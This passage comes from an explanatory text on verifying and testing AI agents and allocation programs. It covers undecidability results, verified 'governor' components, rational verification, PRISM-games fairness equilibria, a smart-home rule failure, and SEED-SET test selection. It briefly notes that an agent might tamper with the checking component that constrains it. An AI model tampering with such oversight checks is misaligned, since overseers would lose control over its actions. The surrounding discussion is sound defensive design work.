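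However, finite problems can be far too large to check exhaustively. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle check all 2^L inputs, but at 300 bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. If a developer puts the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until it outputs a stop signal, the calculation is no longer guaranteed to finish unless something forces the loop to end.

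Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output and, if it fails, replacing it with one known to be acceptable. Jilk describes a similar "governor", which is much easier to verify than the agent itself and doesn't need a new proof when the agent learns. Like the shields described earlier, such a component can enforce a rule on an agent that nobody fully understands. The designer still needs a rule that a program can check, and has to stop the agent from tampering with the component.

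Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps verify only one system at a time. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general procedure for certifying properties across all finite systems. No algorithm can always predict whether a system that rewrites its own code will remain safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have lasting safety certificates.

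A system can keep changing and still obey a particular rule. For example, an allocator could keep rewriting its policy while a fixed, verified component rejects every allocation below the floor. The impossibility results are compatible with this, because they show only that a developer can't build an arbitrary system first and count on a universal checker to verify it afterwards.

### When agents pursue their own interests

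A rule can also fail when the allocator works perfectly but the other agents behave strategically. In the three-good example, whoever starts, turn-taking gives both agents at least their maximin shares if each picks its favourite remaining good. But if agent 2 starts by taking good 1, as in the manipulation described earlier, agent 1 gets only good 3, worth 35, below its maximin share of 45.

*Rational verification* checks which properties a system has when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) focuses on whether at least one equilibrium has the required property.

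A positive answer can be weak reassurance. Suppose agent 1 threatens to take good 2 if agent 2 takes good 1. Agent 2 would then end up with goods 1 and 3, worth 60, so it takes good 2 first and gets 65 instead. The outcome is (45, 65), which meets both maximin shares. This is a Nash equilibrium because agent 1 never has to carry out the threat. But carrying it out would give agent 1 a utility of 20 instead of 35, so agent 2 has little reason to believe it. A designer would want the property to hold in every plausible equilibrium, not just in one.

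Rational verification is also much harder than ordinary model checking. If the goals and the specification can be any formulas in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing behaviour over time, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time can grow roughly like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the input. At n = 5, this is about 4 billion, and at n = 10 it has more than 300 digits.

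The problem is easier to solve when the goals and specification are simpler. One such class, GR(1), covers requirements such as "if every clinic keeps sending requests, every clinic keeps getting scanner time". When the goals and the specification both have this form, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. If each agent wants the highest long-run average payoff, the problem is NP-complete for a GR(1) specification and PSPACE-complete for one in full temporal logic. Gutierrez and colleagues show that finding outcomes that meet a requirement on the sum of utilities or on the smallest utility falls into the same two complexity classes.

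### Social fairness in PRISM-games

PRISM-games is a model checker for systems in which several agents make decisions and some events depend on chance. It searches for strategies that form an equilibrium from every state of the game, which rules out empty threats like agent 1's. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added a criterion, *social fairness*, which selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the best-off and worst-off agents. It also added *correlated equilibria*, in which agents follow a shared random signal, like a traffic light, and none can gain by ignoring it.

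In one example, three cars meet at an intersection, and car 2's path crosses the other two. A car that gets through safely has a utility of 5, a car that waits has −5, and if all three wait, each has −10. Crashes are far worse. In the equilibrium with the highest total utility, car 2 waits and the utilities are (5, −5, 5). With a shared signal, the socially fair equilibrium lets car 2 go half the time and the other two go the other half, so each car has an expected utility of 0. Without a signal, the cars mostly wait in the fairest Nash equilibrium by the same criterion, and their expected utilities are between −9.3 and −9.9. Every car then does worse than car 2 does in the equilibrium with the highest total.

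One case study concerns Aloha, a protocol for sharing a communication channel. Each user wants to send one packet of data as soon as possible. If k users transmit at once, each succeeds with probability q/k, where q was 0.8 in the reported timing tests. A user whose transmission fails waits for a random number of time slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each further failure, up to a limit.

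The equilibrium with the best total has one user transmit first and the others take turns, so the last user has the longest expected wait. The socially fair equilibrium chooses who goes next with a shared random signal that gives everyone an equal chance at first and later favours users who have had fewer opportunities. This equalises the users' expected times and changes their total by less than 2%.

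The computing time shows how quickly such problems grow:

| Users | States in the model | Time for the best total | Time for social fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,778 | 2.1 seconds | 23.3 seconds |
| 3 | 107,799 | 80.1 seconds | 114.6 seconds |
| 5 | 1,797,742 | 82 minutes | Unfinished after 2 hours |

Both columns are for correlated equilibria. The five-user model had a lower limit on waiting times, so it was simpler in that respect than the other two. The researchers expected better software to speed up the fairness calculation substantially, but the software would still have to handle the growing number of states. A hospital with hundreds of patients would need a much simpler model.

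Small models can still expose flaws in a design. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes a study of a protocol for managing energy use among many participants. Model checking showed that the protocol had weaknesses when some participants acted selfishly, and a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem.

The results also depend on what the model assumes about the agents. An equilibrium calculated from the wrong utilities may not predict what real agents do, and real agents may not find an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium accounts for only one agent changing its strategy at a time. If two airlines might collude over runway slots, the designer should model them as a single player, which PRISM-games can do.

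### When the program follows the wrong rule

Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work in which a program followed its rule correctly but did the wrong thing. They gave a smart home the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means. If there was a fire in the dark, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. The designers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

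People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program classified the use of electricity as a harmful means to a good result. The principle forbids such means, so the home was not evacuated. The team that built the system couldn't agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on rather than as a means of getting people out.

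Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that stakeholders' approval isn't enough. Someone could easily approve the principle and both numbers without noticing what they imply together. They therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well as checking that the program follows its theory. For instance, a designer could require the home to evacuate in every fire, whatever the time of day. Scenario tests work when people agree on the right answer. People don't agree on who should get good 3, so no scenario test can determine whether an allocator should choose (80, 40) or (45, 65).

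The score introduced in 2018 for offering donated livers in the UK may be a real example of a rule that a program follows but people dispute. It estimates how much longer each patient would live over the next five years with a transplant than without one. Suppose one patient would live three years without a liver and 40 with it, while another would live one year without it and six with it. The first patient gains two years and the second gains four, because only the first five years count. Critics have argued that this limit disadvantages younger patients, who may have the most to gain in later years. An auditor could confirm that a liver went to the patient with the highest score, but this wouldn't show that five years was the right period.

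A proof, like a rule, can fail to prevent harm when labels are wrong. For example, ETHAN may land among people if its planner has labelled their field as empty. Jilk argues more broadly that verifying an agent's high-level reasoning shows that it has good intentions, but the results also depend on how it interprets its sensors, how it carries out its plans and how the world responds. Nobody has the complete model of the world needed to guarantee results.

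This is a good reason not to promise certainty about outcomes, but it affects some allocation rules more than others. When a hospital's program assigns a scanner hour, the decision is an entry in a database, so the designer can verify a rule against using the patient's language in that decision without predicting how the scan will affect the patient's health. A rule that the hour must go to whoever will benefit most depends on such a prediction, and so does any rule about emergencies if a nurse or a program has to judge which cases qualify.

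### Testing learned agents with SEED-SET

Many learned agents are too complex to prove anything useful about, so developers have to test them. Each test may require a simulation that takes a lot of computation and a person's judgement of the result. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li et al., 2026) proposes a way to choose the most informative tests. The method separates measurable outcomes, such as cost, from stakeholders' views of those outcomes.

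The program fits two statistical models as testing proceeds. One predicts the measurable results of a scenario, and the other predicts how much a stakeholder would like those results. It learns the second from comparisons, in which the stakeholder sees two sets of results and says which is better. To choose the next tests, the program scores possible scenarios by adding together:

- how much a test should teach it about the measurable results;
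- how much it should teach it about the stakeholder's preferences;
- how highly it expects the stakeholder to rate the results.

One study examined where to install small power sources on an electricity grid and what limits to set on them. The larger version had 40 adjustable values. The program measured how even the voltage was, how much the design cost, and how well it served neglected areas and withstood problems. In another study, a drone had to decide whether to keep searching for fires or spray a chemical retardant, while the program varied the layout of buildings and trees.

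In both studies, SEED-SET found scenarios that scored higher on the chosen preferences than those found by random testing or by methods that predict preferences directly from the scenario. Its advantage was clearest in the larger problems. Parashar and colleagues report up to "2× more optimal test cases", which could mean more cases or better ones. They also report 1.25 times better coverage of the possible scenarios. Removing parts of the scoring formula in the drone study made the results worse.

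GPT-4o, rather than stakeholders, made the comparisons behind these results, following instructions such as to put neglected areas first and cost second. The paper then scores the power-grid scenarios with its own formula, the measure for neglected areas minus half the cost. This is a reasonable test of whether the method can find what the instructions describe, but it doesn't show that residents of a neglected area would make the same judgements. The paper also applies the method to data on people's travel choices, but those are consumer choices more than moral ones.

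The drone study searched for high chemical damage and a high risk of fire spreading, so it could expose harmful cases, while the power-grid study searched for designs that the stakeholder would like. Searching for preferred designs is useful for planning a grid, but finding out how badly an allocator can treat a neighbourhood requires searching for the outcomes that its residents would like least.

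The method assumes that the system doesn't change during testing, that the testers know the full range of scenarios, and that they have listed every measure that matters. If the list omits how long an area goes without power, the search may never reveal that one village bears all the outages. The method also allows for some noise in people's answers but assumes their underlying preferences are truthful and stable.

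An agent can pass a long series of tests and still fail in use. If it passes 300 tests drawn at random from the cases it will face, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of those cases. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a year could still make almost 1,000 mistakes. This calculation doesn't apply to SEED-SET, which chooses its tests deliberately rather than at random. A developer would need both a deliberate search, which is better for finding failures, and a random sample, which is better for estimating how often they occur.

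Test results can also become outdated when the developer updates the model, the organisation changes the model's instructions or applicants start describing their needs differently. An organisation that uses a language model to allocate resources can rely less on earlier tests if an ordinary program checks every allocation before it takes effect. The program could reject any allocation that gives someone less than a guaranteed minimum or leaves more envy than EF1 allows, since both are quick to check. But if the language model also reads the applications and fills in the utilities, the program will be checking the allocation against the model's own estimates.
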